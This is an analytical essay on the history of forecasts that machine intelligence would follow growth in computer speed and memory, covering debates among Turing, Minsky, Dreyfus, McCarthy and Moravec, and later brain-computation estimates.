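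An obvious objection to the estimate of speed is that it compares one part of a computer with one nerve cell, although a computer of that time did one operation after another and the brain's cells all work at once. Scientists then believed that the brain had about ten billion cells, so a machine that did the work of each cell in turn, a thousand times as fast as the cell itself, would still be ten million times slower than the brain. Turing would presumably have answered that a program need not copy every cell. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

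### What a slower machine could already compute

Turing also had a more general reason to doubt that speed was the obstacle, which is that digital computers are universal. One of his examples is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, stops when somebody moves a lever, and lights a lamp in one of the positions. A table can describe the wheel completely by listing, for each position and each setting of the lever, which position comes next and whether the lamp is lit. A computer that stores the table can imitate the wheel by looking up one entry after another. The same holds for any machine that moves in distinct steps among a finite number of states, including any other digital computer. (The full table for another computer would be impossibly long, but a short list of rules for carrying out its instructions does the same job.)

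If a computer in 2000 could run an intelligent program, a 1967 computer with enough memory could run it too, by imitating the newer machine step by step, but it would take much longer. Extra speed therefore does not expand what a computer can compute in principle. If nobody in 1967 knew what steps an intelligent program should follow, a faster computer would only have carried out the wrong steps more quickly. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, later argued that anyone who blamed a lack of speed should be able to show an intelligent program running slowly.

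*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted the universality argument that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. Shannon then described two limits of the argument. A machine that imitates another generally runs much more slowly, a delay the theory ignores. Somebody would also have to describe the original machine in every detail, which nobody could do for the brain.

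The need for an exact description supports Turing's view that the program was the main problem, but the delay counts against it. A task that takes one hour on a machine 100,000 times as fast takes more than eleven years on the old one. Programmers work largely by trial and error, and they cannot correct a program if its first result takes a decade to arrive. A faster computer may therefore help people find a program that a slower one could, in principle, have run. The universality argument also assumes that the slower machine has enough memory, so it counts against only the speed half of Kahn and Wiener's measure.

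### What held back the programs of the 1960s

The IBM 704 computer provided some evidence that programs mattered more than machines. Marvin Minsky, who had started an artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with McCarthy, told the same panel that the 704 was by then solving problems about ten times as difficult as it had in 1958 or 1959. Since the model had not changed, better programs presumably accounted for most of the gain. Minsky even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory.

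Memory was a constraint. In a 1966 special issue of Scientific American on computers, Minsky described a program by his student Thomas Evans that solved a common type of intelligence-test problem: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five others? The program listed the parts of each figure and the relations between them, such as one shape lying inside another. It worked out what had changed between A and B, then chose the answer that fitted the same change with the least adjustment. Evans's evidence suggested that it could score at about the level of a tenth-grade pupil. He had to stop improving it when it no longer fitted into the computer's memory in one piece. Mainly because it did not fit, each problem took several minutes, and Minsky expected a new and much larger memory to cut this to a few seconds.

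Another student, Daniel Bobrow, had written a program that solved algebra problems stated in ordinary English. He believed that with more memory it could understand most of the problems in a first algebra textbook. In both cases, extra capacity would have helped, but only because somebody had already written a program that could use it.

Minsky listed several obstacles besides limited computer capacity. People and time had been just as scarce, and some projects had run into programming difficulties. He thought work on translation and theorem proving had disappointed because the programs handled complex formal systems without representing their meaning. Researchers also could not simply combine several narrow programs into a versatile one, because each represented objects and concepts in its own way. A larger memory could hold all the programs at once, but it would not enable them to use one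 another's results.

People with more practical aims came to similar conclusions. In the same issue of Scientific American, Ben-Ami Lipetz wrote about using computers to index and search documents, which often requires a machine to recognise that two different phrases mean the same thing. He said that faster, larger and cheaper computers would certainly be necessary but were "not the complete answer". He expected a better understanding of how people make such judgments to contribute most.

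Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat him consistently. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune* magazine, reports his view that the computer's limitations lie in people, not in the machine. He thought that people needed a higher order of understanding than the intelligence they wanted a machine to imitate in order to instruct it to be intelligent. On this view, a computer a hundred billion times as powerful would be no more intelligent until its programmers understood more.

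Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine that copied the brain, but he thought this very unlikely because scientists knew too little about how brain cells connect. Burck adds that a copy would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But he also says the brain has ten billion cells with an average of a hundred connections each, which would bring the total to only about 10.5 billion dollars. Even with ten thousand connections per cell, the total would be about a trillion dollars. Samuel's objection about the wiring was much stronger than the objection about cost.

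### Combinatorial explosion

Many of the problems that researchers wanted computers to solve involve searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A problem with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion combinations, and one with 300 has about 10⁹⁰. Each added choice doubles the work, so doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more choice in the same time.

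In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann asked whether computers might one day become fast enough to overcome this, and used physics to argue that they could not. A computer has to represent information physically, for example by energy levels that it can tell apart. Its total energy is at most mc², where m is its mass and c is the speed of light. Quantum mechanics limits how finely it can distinguish energies in a given time, and this limit depends on Planck's constant, h. Dividing one by the other gives a maximum rate of

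mc² ÷ h bits per second.

For one gram, mc² is about 9 × 10²⁰ ergs and h is about 6.6 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, so the rate is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Bremermann rounded it up to 2 × 10⁴⁷. He offered this as a conjecture and considered it generous, since no real machine could turn its whole mass into signals.

The figure is far beyond any real computer, but the number of combinations in a problem can quickly exceed it. A one-tonne computer working at the limit would need about 10³⁷ seconds to go through all the combinations of 300 yes-or-no choices, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If the whole Earth had been such a computer since it formed, it would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits, while chess is usually estimated to have about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. Bremermann concluded that faster computers would help greatly, but that problems with vast numbers of possibilities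 called for better methods.

Chess also shows the practical effect of the growth that Kahn and Wiener forecast. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so for a program that examines every line of play, each additional half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number of positions to consider by about 35. If the example machine, which does 200,000 additions a second, needs the equivalent of a thousand additions to judge one position, it can judge 200 positions a second. Searching three half-moves ahead means judging 35³, or 42,875, positions, which takes about three and a half minutes.

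If the machine becomes S times as fast, the number of extra half-moves it can search in the same time is

log₁₀(S) ÷ log₁₀(35) = log₁₀(S) ÷ 1.54.

Ten orders of magnitude in speed therefore give 10 ÷ 1.54, or about 6.5 more half-moves.

A program can do better by pruning, which means leaving out lines that cannot affect its choice. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 or so replies, because one good reply is all the opponent needs. In the ideal case, where the program always looks at the best moves first, the number of positions grows by a factor of about √35, or 5.9, for each half-move instead of 35. The same increase in speed then gives about 13 extra half-moves, twice as many as without pruning.

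But ten orders of magnitude in Kahn and Wiener's product mean only five in speed if memory grows equally, which halves both results.

| Growth by 2000 | Rise in speed | Extra half-moves, full search | Extra half-moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product grows 10⁵ times | 316 times | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Product grows 10¹⁰ times | 100,000 times | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product grows 10¹¹ times | 316,000 times | 3.6 | 7.1 |
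| Product grows 10¹⁶ times | 100 million times | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Speed alone grows 10¹⁰ times | 10 billion times | 6.5 | 13 |

The added memory does little to deepen the search, because a program that follows one line at a time needs to store only the positions on that line. Storing positions it has already evaluated can save some work. A game of forty moves on each side has eighty half-moves, so even the fastest growth in the table leaves a program very far from searching to the end. The calculation does not measure how much each extra half-move improves play, and the chess machines of later decades showed that this gain could be large.

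The same difficulty affects any attempt to make the computer find its own program. A program only 1,000 bits long is one of about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of bits. In the late 1950s, R. M. Friedberg had a computer evolve a very simple program by small changes, and it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the failure of several early experiments with "self-organizing" programs on too much random trial and error.

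In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reported on artificial intelligence for the British Science Research Council. One of his central arguments was that the combinatorial explosion was a general reason for the field's disappointments, because methods that worked on small problems broke down as a program's store of knowledge grew. Even comparing each fact with every other takes work that grows with the square of the number of facts, so filling a larger memory can make the program's task harder. According to a history cited by Muehlhauser, the report led the government to end its support for artificial intelligence research in all but two universities.

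### Heuristics

The researchers Lighthill was criticising already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Minsky had begun the main part of his 1966 article with it, and he agreed that trying every possibility was out of the question for most interesting problems. He argued that an intelligent program instead uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and deciding when to stop.

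Samuel's checkers program examined only thousands of positions, although a complete analysis of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰. It looked a few moves ahead and judged each position it reached by simple features, such as how many pieces each side had and how far they had advanced. This judgment was too crude to pick good moves by itself, but it worked much better when the program applied it several moves ahead.

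Dividing a problem into parts can reduce the search even more. If a solution takes ten steps and there are ten options at each, a blind search has 10¹⁰ possible sequences to try. If the program can identify a halfway point that the solution must pass through, it can search for two solutions of five steps, each with 10⁵ possible sequences, for a total of 200,000. The search is 50,000 times smaller, which saves as much time as a computer 50,000 times faster would. But the program has to find a useful halfway point. Minsky noted that it could otherwise get lost in a growing number of irrelevant subgoals, and he considered planning one of the most important areas for research.

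This is a good answer to anyone who takes Bremermann's limit as proof that machines cannot be intelligent. People play chess and prove theorems with brains that also obey the laws of physics, so these activities cannot require an exhaustive search. But this answer does not help Kahn and Wiener much. If one good idea about how to divide a problem can achieve as much as decades of hardware growth, a hardware forecast is a poor guide to when computers will solve the problem.

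Still, in checkers at least, capacity made a difference once a good heuristic program existed. According to Burck, Samuel said that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would have taken a person years, and that it used no technique unknown to people. Chess programs of 1964 ran on similar computers but played no better than an advanced novice. Samuel said this was because chess is much more complex and nobody had yet given it enough time or thought.

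### Dreyfus and his critics

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought heuristics would not be enough either. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), his report for the RAND Corporation, traced the field's confidence to early programs that showed simple forms of intelligence, and to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that were true, a sufficiently elaborate program could do any kind of thinking. Kahn and Wiener's inference seems to need a similar belief, because extra speed and memory mainly let a computer handle more complexity.

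Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that programs for digital computers leave out. One is fringe consciousness, a background awareness of things one is not attending to. A chess player may sense that something is wrong on one side of the board before examining any particular move. Another is the ability to tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental. The last is tolerance of ambiguity, as when a listener follows a vague remark without first working out every meaning it could have. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and held that the two that do not depend on these abilities could be programmed. Significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only example.

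If Dreyfus was right, early success followed by more of the same would not lead to understanding, and growth in the speed-memory product is more of the same. A computer with ten billion times the capacity would still process information in the way he thought inadequate, only faster and in larger amounts.

Paul Armer of RAND had already suggested thinking of intelligence instead as a continuum with many dimensions, on which people and machines both have a place. A machine may be far ahead of people on one dimension and far behind on another, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is intelligent. In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman adopted this picture and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle anywhere on the continuum. They argued that existing programs were at the low end but moving in the right direction. Dreyfus replied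 that by this standard the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

Armer's picture of intelligence as having many dimensions fits Kahn and Wiener's cautious wording, since a machine could match people in "some" abilities by advancing on a few dimensions. But it gives no reason to expect progress on one dimension, such as arithmetic, to bring progress on the others.

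Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, attacked the report in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do a job because he could not imagine how one might work. The objection is sound, since many algorithms were hard to imagine until somebody found them. But it only defeats the argument for impossibility, and gives no reason to expect an algorithm for understanding, let alone one by 2000.

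Part of the dispute came from loose wording. Muehlhauser observes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of his day. Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the universality of digital computers, unless the brain does something that nobody could ever describe exactly. The narrower claim concerns only those methods, and Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticism of them was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had turned out.

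Shannon had made a related point in 1961, without claiming that anything was impossible. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single component would have an easily described task. He expected suitable components to exist within a decade and thought the design would be the hard part. Like Dreyfus, he wanted computers to be organised differently, and the speed-memory product does not measure how a computer is organised.

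Minsky's 1966 article in Scientific American is the most confident statement of the optimistic view. He conceded that only about thirty experiments had been as advanced as those he described, and that each program worked in one narrow area. But he thought researchers had discovered how to turn descriptions of thought processes into programs. He expected that programs would eventually reason by analogy from one kind of problem to another, and that a program with a model of its own workings could improve itself. After that, he wrote, progress would be rapid, and it was unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He mentioned limited memory as a past difficulty, but he did not base his predictions on any forecast of hardware.

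### What experts expected

Despite the many objections in print, surveys do not show that people who knew the field widely judged it unreasonable to expect human-like machines by 2000. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their automation panel's median forecast was that, before the end of the century, a machine would be able to understand a standard intelligence test and score above 150.

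The British researcher Donald Michie published a more direct survey in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. They answered in 1972, 28 years before 2000, so between 27 and 59 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence by 2000. That level is considerably higher than the "some" human-like abilities that Kahn and Wiener thought possible. The sample was small, however, and people who choose to work in a field may be more hopeful about it than others.

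Some well-known researchers were more optimistic than average. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. With three years left, he told Burck that he stood by it. His most quoted forecast, usually dated to 1965, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant general human-level intelligence, because in the same passage Simon assigns people the jobs in which they would keep a comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings or face to face with others. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in those jobs than in others, so Simon may still have meant that machines would be able to do any human work.

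Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all. When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked whether he would live to see it. Most early publications on artificial intelligence gave no dates, so the surviving forecasts may come mainly from people who were confident enough to give a date.

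These forecasts of machine intelligence do not show that experts expected capacity to cause it, and several of the optimists clearly thought otherwise. Minsky told Burck that in ten years we might have a machine that could carry on a reasonable conversation, in five if "we work hard", and perhaps never if "we loaf". Computers would have become faster in all three cases, so he must have thought progress depended mainly on the researchers. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell likewise imagined that a creative computer would come from a very large, self-modifying program written by many people over a long period. Such a program would need a large memory, but they did not suggest that the memory would produce the program.

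The British mathematician I. J. Good came closer to arguing from capacity. In 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is handicapped by its small brain. After that, he thought, building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would mostly be a matter of spending many times as much money. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In his account, making a machine larger makes it more intelligent, but only after somebody has found a design that works at the size of a lizard.

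## Forecasts from brain-equivalent hardware: Moravec's case and McCarthy's reply

Good estimated the price of his machine without working out how much computing a brain does. In May 1976 Moravec, then a student at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, tried to work that out in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He argued that the computers his colleagues used were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and that this shortage was a major reason for the field's disappointing results. If he was right, a hardware forecast like Kahn and Wiener's could give a date for intelligent machines, the year when computers became about a million times more powerful.

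### Two estimates of the shortfall

Moravec made one estimate from human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as producing pictures of a million points each. Near the retina, thin layers of nerve cells apply simple operations to the whole picture, such as picking out edges or movement. The visual cortex, which does most of the later processing, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer that performs one such operation. He therefore supposed that each picture goes through a thousand operations. At ten pictures a second, this makes

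10 × 1,000 = 10,000 whole-picture operations per second.

A PDP-10 running tightly written code needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a million would take 160 seconds. Matching human vision would therefore take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec acknowledged that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and cut the figure to 100,000.

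His other estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once every thousandth of a second, which gives

40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁻³ seconds = 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

Moravec's information measure put the PDP-10 at 8.5 to 27 million bits per second, which made the brain equivalent to 1.5 to 4.7 million PDP-10s. He called this about a million.

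The two results agree well, but both depend on debatable assumptions. The vision estimate assumes that the deep layers of the cortex work like the layers near the retina, the only ones then understood in detail. The whole-brain estimate counts a free choice by every neuron a thousand times a second, but for the PDP-10 it counts only the choices its instructions allow. Moravec pointed out this difference himself. If a processor has 100,000 switching devices that can each change in a ten-millionth of a second, and they are counted as he counted neurons, its power is 10¹² bits per second, and the brain is only 40 times ahead. He reasonably preferred the larger gap because programmers have to work through a machine's instructions and cannot rewire it for each task. But the famous factor of a million still depends heavily on what one chooses to count.

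Moravec thought closing the gap would be affordable. The price of electronic components had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars and household appliances, and then the usual tenfold fall over the five after that. In 1976, a million dollars bought a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. After a thousandfold fall in cost, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, and human equivalence would be within reach by about 1986. A large part of the essay describes a network that would let so many processors exchange messages.

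### Why power might matter

Moravec compared artificial intelligence to the history of flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early designers struggled because their engines produced too little power for their weight. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power. Engineers refined the shape of wings most effectively once they had some experience with bad aeroplanes that flew. He thought that researchers seeking clever, efficient programs for weak computers were like people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles.

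Moravec argued that more computing power would help researchers write better programs. They could try out wasteful schemes, and comparing the results would often suggest improvements. They could also use convenient programming languages, which he estimated made programs 10 to 100 times slower but much easier to produce. Better programs would in turn help people write the next ones. Moravec also claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", and that only slow machines kept researchers from using them.

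The analogy depends largely on this last claim. A shingle is a real object that needs only enough thrust to fly. The equivalent in artificial intelligence would be a crude program that already did the right thing, but far too slowly. If researchers had such programs, they could use a hardware forecast to predict when the programs would become useful, but otherwise more computing power would only help them search for such programs.

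Moravec was also optimistic because evolution had produced considerable intelligence several times, in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals. He took this as a sign that intelligence need not be very hard to construct. The argument supports the view that machine intelligence is possible, but it is little help in predicting when it will arrive, since evolution worked for hundreds of millions of years on an enormous number of animals.

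### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, answered within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file dated 29 May, he wrote that he doubted the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in artificial intelligence would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

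McCarthy was therefore denying that a millionfold increase was either sufficient or necessary. Yet he granted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" such an increase. These positions are consistent, because something that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still be part of the quickest route. But the concession narrows the dispute considerably. McCarthy and Moravec then disagree mainly about what research most lacked, and McCarthy allowed that Moravec might be right about that.

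The denial matters more to a forecaster than the concession, because it contradicts the assumption behind Kahn and Wiener's inference at any level of hardware that they or Moravec had in mind for the near future.

McCarthy agreed with the general optimism of Moravec's argument from evolution, but not with all of its reasoning. He wrote that animals have the mechanisms that could evolve, and that engineers can use some designs that evolution could not produce. This weakens the case for measuring computers against brains, because an intelligent machine might work quite differently from a brain and need much more or much less computing.

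He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and he used Moravec's own figures to show why.

### The slow-running test

Moravec's estimate for vision implies a thousand operations on each picture, each taking 160 seconds on a PDP-10. One picture of a million points would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time in his research. On the newer KL-10, which McCarthy took to be five times as fast, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, a program started in the evening could finish a full human-quality analysis of one picture by the next morning, so the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable".

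Nobody demonstrated it, because nobody knew which thousand operations to run. Scientists understood a few of the operations near the retina, and the number of others was estimated from the thickness of the cortex. The slow-running test is very effective against a claim of this kind because it takes little effort, needs no theory of intelligence, and shows whether a program exists but runs too slowly or has yet to be written.

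Memory is one limit on the test. Moravec qualified his figure of 160 seconds with "if storage constraints permitted it". At eight bits a point, a picture of a million points takes up 8 million of the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of memory, which leaves little room for a program or its results. But the proviso doesn't help his case here, because a simple operation on one point depends only on the points around it. The machine can therefore work through the picture in strips and keep the rest on disk. By his figures, the disk could transfer 6.4 million bits a second, so reading the picture and writing the result would add only two or three seconds to the 160.

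Other programs cannot be cut into strips. Moravec thought it "next to useless" to simulate his network of processors on an ordinary computer, because the simulation would need more memory than the computer had and would keep jumping around in it. The simulation would spend most of its time waiting for the disk. A program that draws unpredictably on a very large store of knowledge would have the same problem. The test therefore fails, like the universality argument, for a program that needs far more memory than the machine has.

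The other limit is the delay that a slow machine adds to trial and error. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of the essay, Moravec (1978) kept the sentence about brute-force solutions that McCarthy had called false, but he added a much better argument from his own work. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles with a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures, which took several hours, before he could tell whether a change had improved it. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so that one trial would have taken days or weeks. He could not reasonably try these ideas, even though some, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, needed hardly any extra programming and seemed almost certain to help.

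The same reasoning applies to McCarthy's example. Suppose a researcher has a nearly correct vision program that takes 160,000 seconds to process a picture. The researcher needs 30 pictures to judge each change and a hundred changes to make the program work. Each trial takes about 56 days, and the whole series takes 15 years. On a machine 100,000 times as fast, a trial takes 48 seconds and the series takes an hour and twenty minutes. The finished program would pass the slow-running test on the old machine, but nobody would have finished it there. When a program has to learn from examples, the computer itself carries out the long series of trials, and the gap between the computing time needed to run the program and the time needed to find it can be far larger.

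So the test refutes Moravec's claim that people already have an intelligent program and lack only the speed to run it. Moravec also claimed that people lack the speed to find such a program, and neither the test nor McCarthy's comments refute that. McCarthy may even have had this second claim in mind when he allowed that the shortest path might include the extra power. But it is much harder to forecast from this claim, because nobody knows how many trials a discovery will take.

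Moravec rated the PDP-10 at about a million instructions a second, so the 160,000 seconds it needed for the full analysis of one picture amounts to 160 billion instructions. By 1998, according to figures he published that year, an individual artificial intelligence program typically had 500 million instructions a second available, enough to finish the analysis in little more than five minutes. Despite this speed, there was still no program for human-level vision, which suggests that McCarthy had the better view in 1976 of what was missing.

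McCarthy's own position was open to a similar challenge. He believed that the computers of 1976 were good enough, but he could not show an intelligent program running on one either, at any speed. He still held this belief decades later, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also wrote that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. He applied this to chess, where in his view the machines made up for missing mechanisms with many millions of times as much computation. Anyone who accepts this rule will find it hard to count any success as evidence for raw power, because heavy computation is itself taken as a sign that a better method remains undiscovered. The rule may be correct, but a user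 who wants a task done may not care whether a better method exists.

### The revisions to 1998

Moravec changed his dates as he repeated the argument. In the 1978 version of his essay, he still expected costs to fall a thousandfold in ten years. In a more popular article of the same year, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) instead extrapolated the older, slower trend of a tenfold fall every five years. He calculated that 10,000 of the largest scientific computers of the day, costing a hundred billion dollars in total, would match one human brain. A 10,000-fold fall in costs would reduce this to ten million dollars by the end of the century. He conceded that the machine would need the right programs, and that people disagreed about how long these would take to write.

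In that article, he based his date for "truly smart machines", 2010, on a comparison with evolution rather than on computing power. About 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. He matched the first three stages with electronic switching in 1920, computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" in 1980, then added another thirty years. The comparison is ingenious, but it depends entirely on which events one chooses.

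Twenty years later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked out the figure afresh. He took the retina to make a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina, which has about 1/100,000 of the brain's volume. For memory, he counted 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) at one byte each, or 100 million megabytes. The two figures fit Amdahl's ratio of one megabyte to one MIPS. He expected that, at the current rate of progress, machines this powerful would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s.

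| Published | Power needed to match a brain | Price of that power | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 million PDP-10s, or 1 million MIPS | $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1978, popular article | About 1 million PDP-10s, or 1 million MIPS | $10 million | About 2000 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | About $1,000 | The 2020s |

The estimated power needed rose a hundredfold between the first row and the last, which greatly affects how one judges the early forecasts. According to the 1998 paper, the most powerful experimental supercomputers of the time could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. They already exceeded the 1976 estimate for a human brain, but fell short of Moravec's new estimate, though within a factor of a hundred. He added that nobody would tie up such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. His economic point is fair,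 but if the required power can rise a hundredfold while hardware improves, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

Costs had also fallen more slowly than he expected in 1976. According to his later history of computing, capacity doubled every two years until the 1980s and then every eighteen months. At those rates, it grew by a factor of about 64 in the ten years from 1976, rather than the thousand he had expected.

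Moravec checked his new estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of that estimate. He based the rating on the 200 million positions it examined each second, at about 16,000 instructions apiece on an ordinary computer. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion Deep Blue beat, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But the check is very weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Moravec had estimated the brain at 10 million MIPS, an efficiency of a third would have seemed plausible too.

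The forecast for the 2020s did well on speed. Nvidia's H100 runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about ten times 100 million MIPS if one FLOP counts as one instruction, though it costs far more than $1,000. But its 80 billion bytes of memory are less than a thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain holds. He had expected memory to grow in proportion to speed, following Amdahl's ratio.

The estimate of the brain's computing power remained very uncertain. In the published comments on the paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual tissue, flat and highly specialised. He suggested comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 or 100 times too low. But his neuron counts imply a lower figure than Moravec's, because they make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, which would require 1 million to 10 million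 MIPS. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of fifty smaller ones, so volume was the better guide.

These figures differ by up to four orders of magnitude. If computers double in power every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, they cover that gap in about thirteen years. The great attraction of the method is that an enormous error in the estimate for the brain produces only a moderate error in the date, but this holds only if hardware determines the date.

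### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec used the history of his own field to show that hardware determines progress in artificial intelligence. General computer power had grown a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but he argued that researchers in the field had seen almost none of the increase. Around 1960 the main centres had some of the largest computers, which ran at a good fraction of one MIPS. As budgets tightened and research groups multiplied, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The PDP-10s of the 1970s ran at just under one MIPS, and so, roughly, did the $100,000 machines of the early 1980s and the later $10,000 workstations. By 1990 one MIPS cost $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything slower. After that the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000 according to Moravec's later slide *AI's Sudden Boil*.

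If this is right, the disappointments of those decades are weak evidence against the link between capacity and intelligence, because the programs never had the necessary capacity. It also means that Kahn and Wiener's trend could hold for computers in general but not for the machines used in AI research.

Moravec's best evidence came from robot vision, where performance had followed processing speed fairly closely. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Finding solid objects in a cluttered scene needed about 10,000 MIPS to be practical, but researchers had already done it on 10-MIPS machines by waiting an hour or so for each result, so some vision programs had passed McCarthy's slow-running test. Moravec wrote that the evidence went no further because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small"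 for more elaborate experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Moravec's evidence was representative. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought progress there depended on computing power, and had chosen problems where they thought it depended on how much their programs knew. If they were right about those problems, faster machines would help little with them, however closely performance followed speed in robot vision. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous stores of knowledge. He may be right, but his answer concedes that a machine could have the power and still lack the knowledge.

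Hanson also asked whether it would help to dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's model, which used invented numbers, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers have enough power for human-level performance after 20 years, and ten researchers with supercomputers have it after 14. But he did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. Many contributions depended on luck, he said, and luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets". Here he treats progress as depending on many people's trials as well as on processing speed, which is close to what the argument about slow experiments had implied in 1978.

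Moravec gave two reasons why the field had gone without faster machines. The major one was a lack of money, and the minor one was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need more computing power.

### Kurzweil, Carlsmith and Cotra

Later writers used better data to estimate the brain's computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew on Moravec's estimate among others and put the figure at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020. He predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods of making the estimate and judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. He thought much higher and much lower figures were possible, and he stressed that enough computing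 power would not by itself supply the software, which might be very hard to create.

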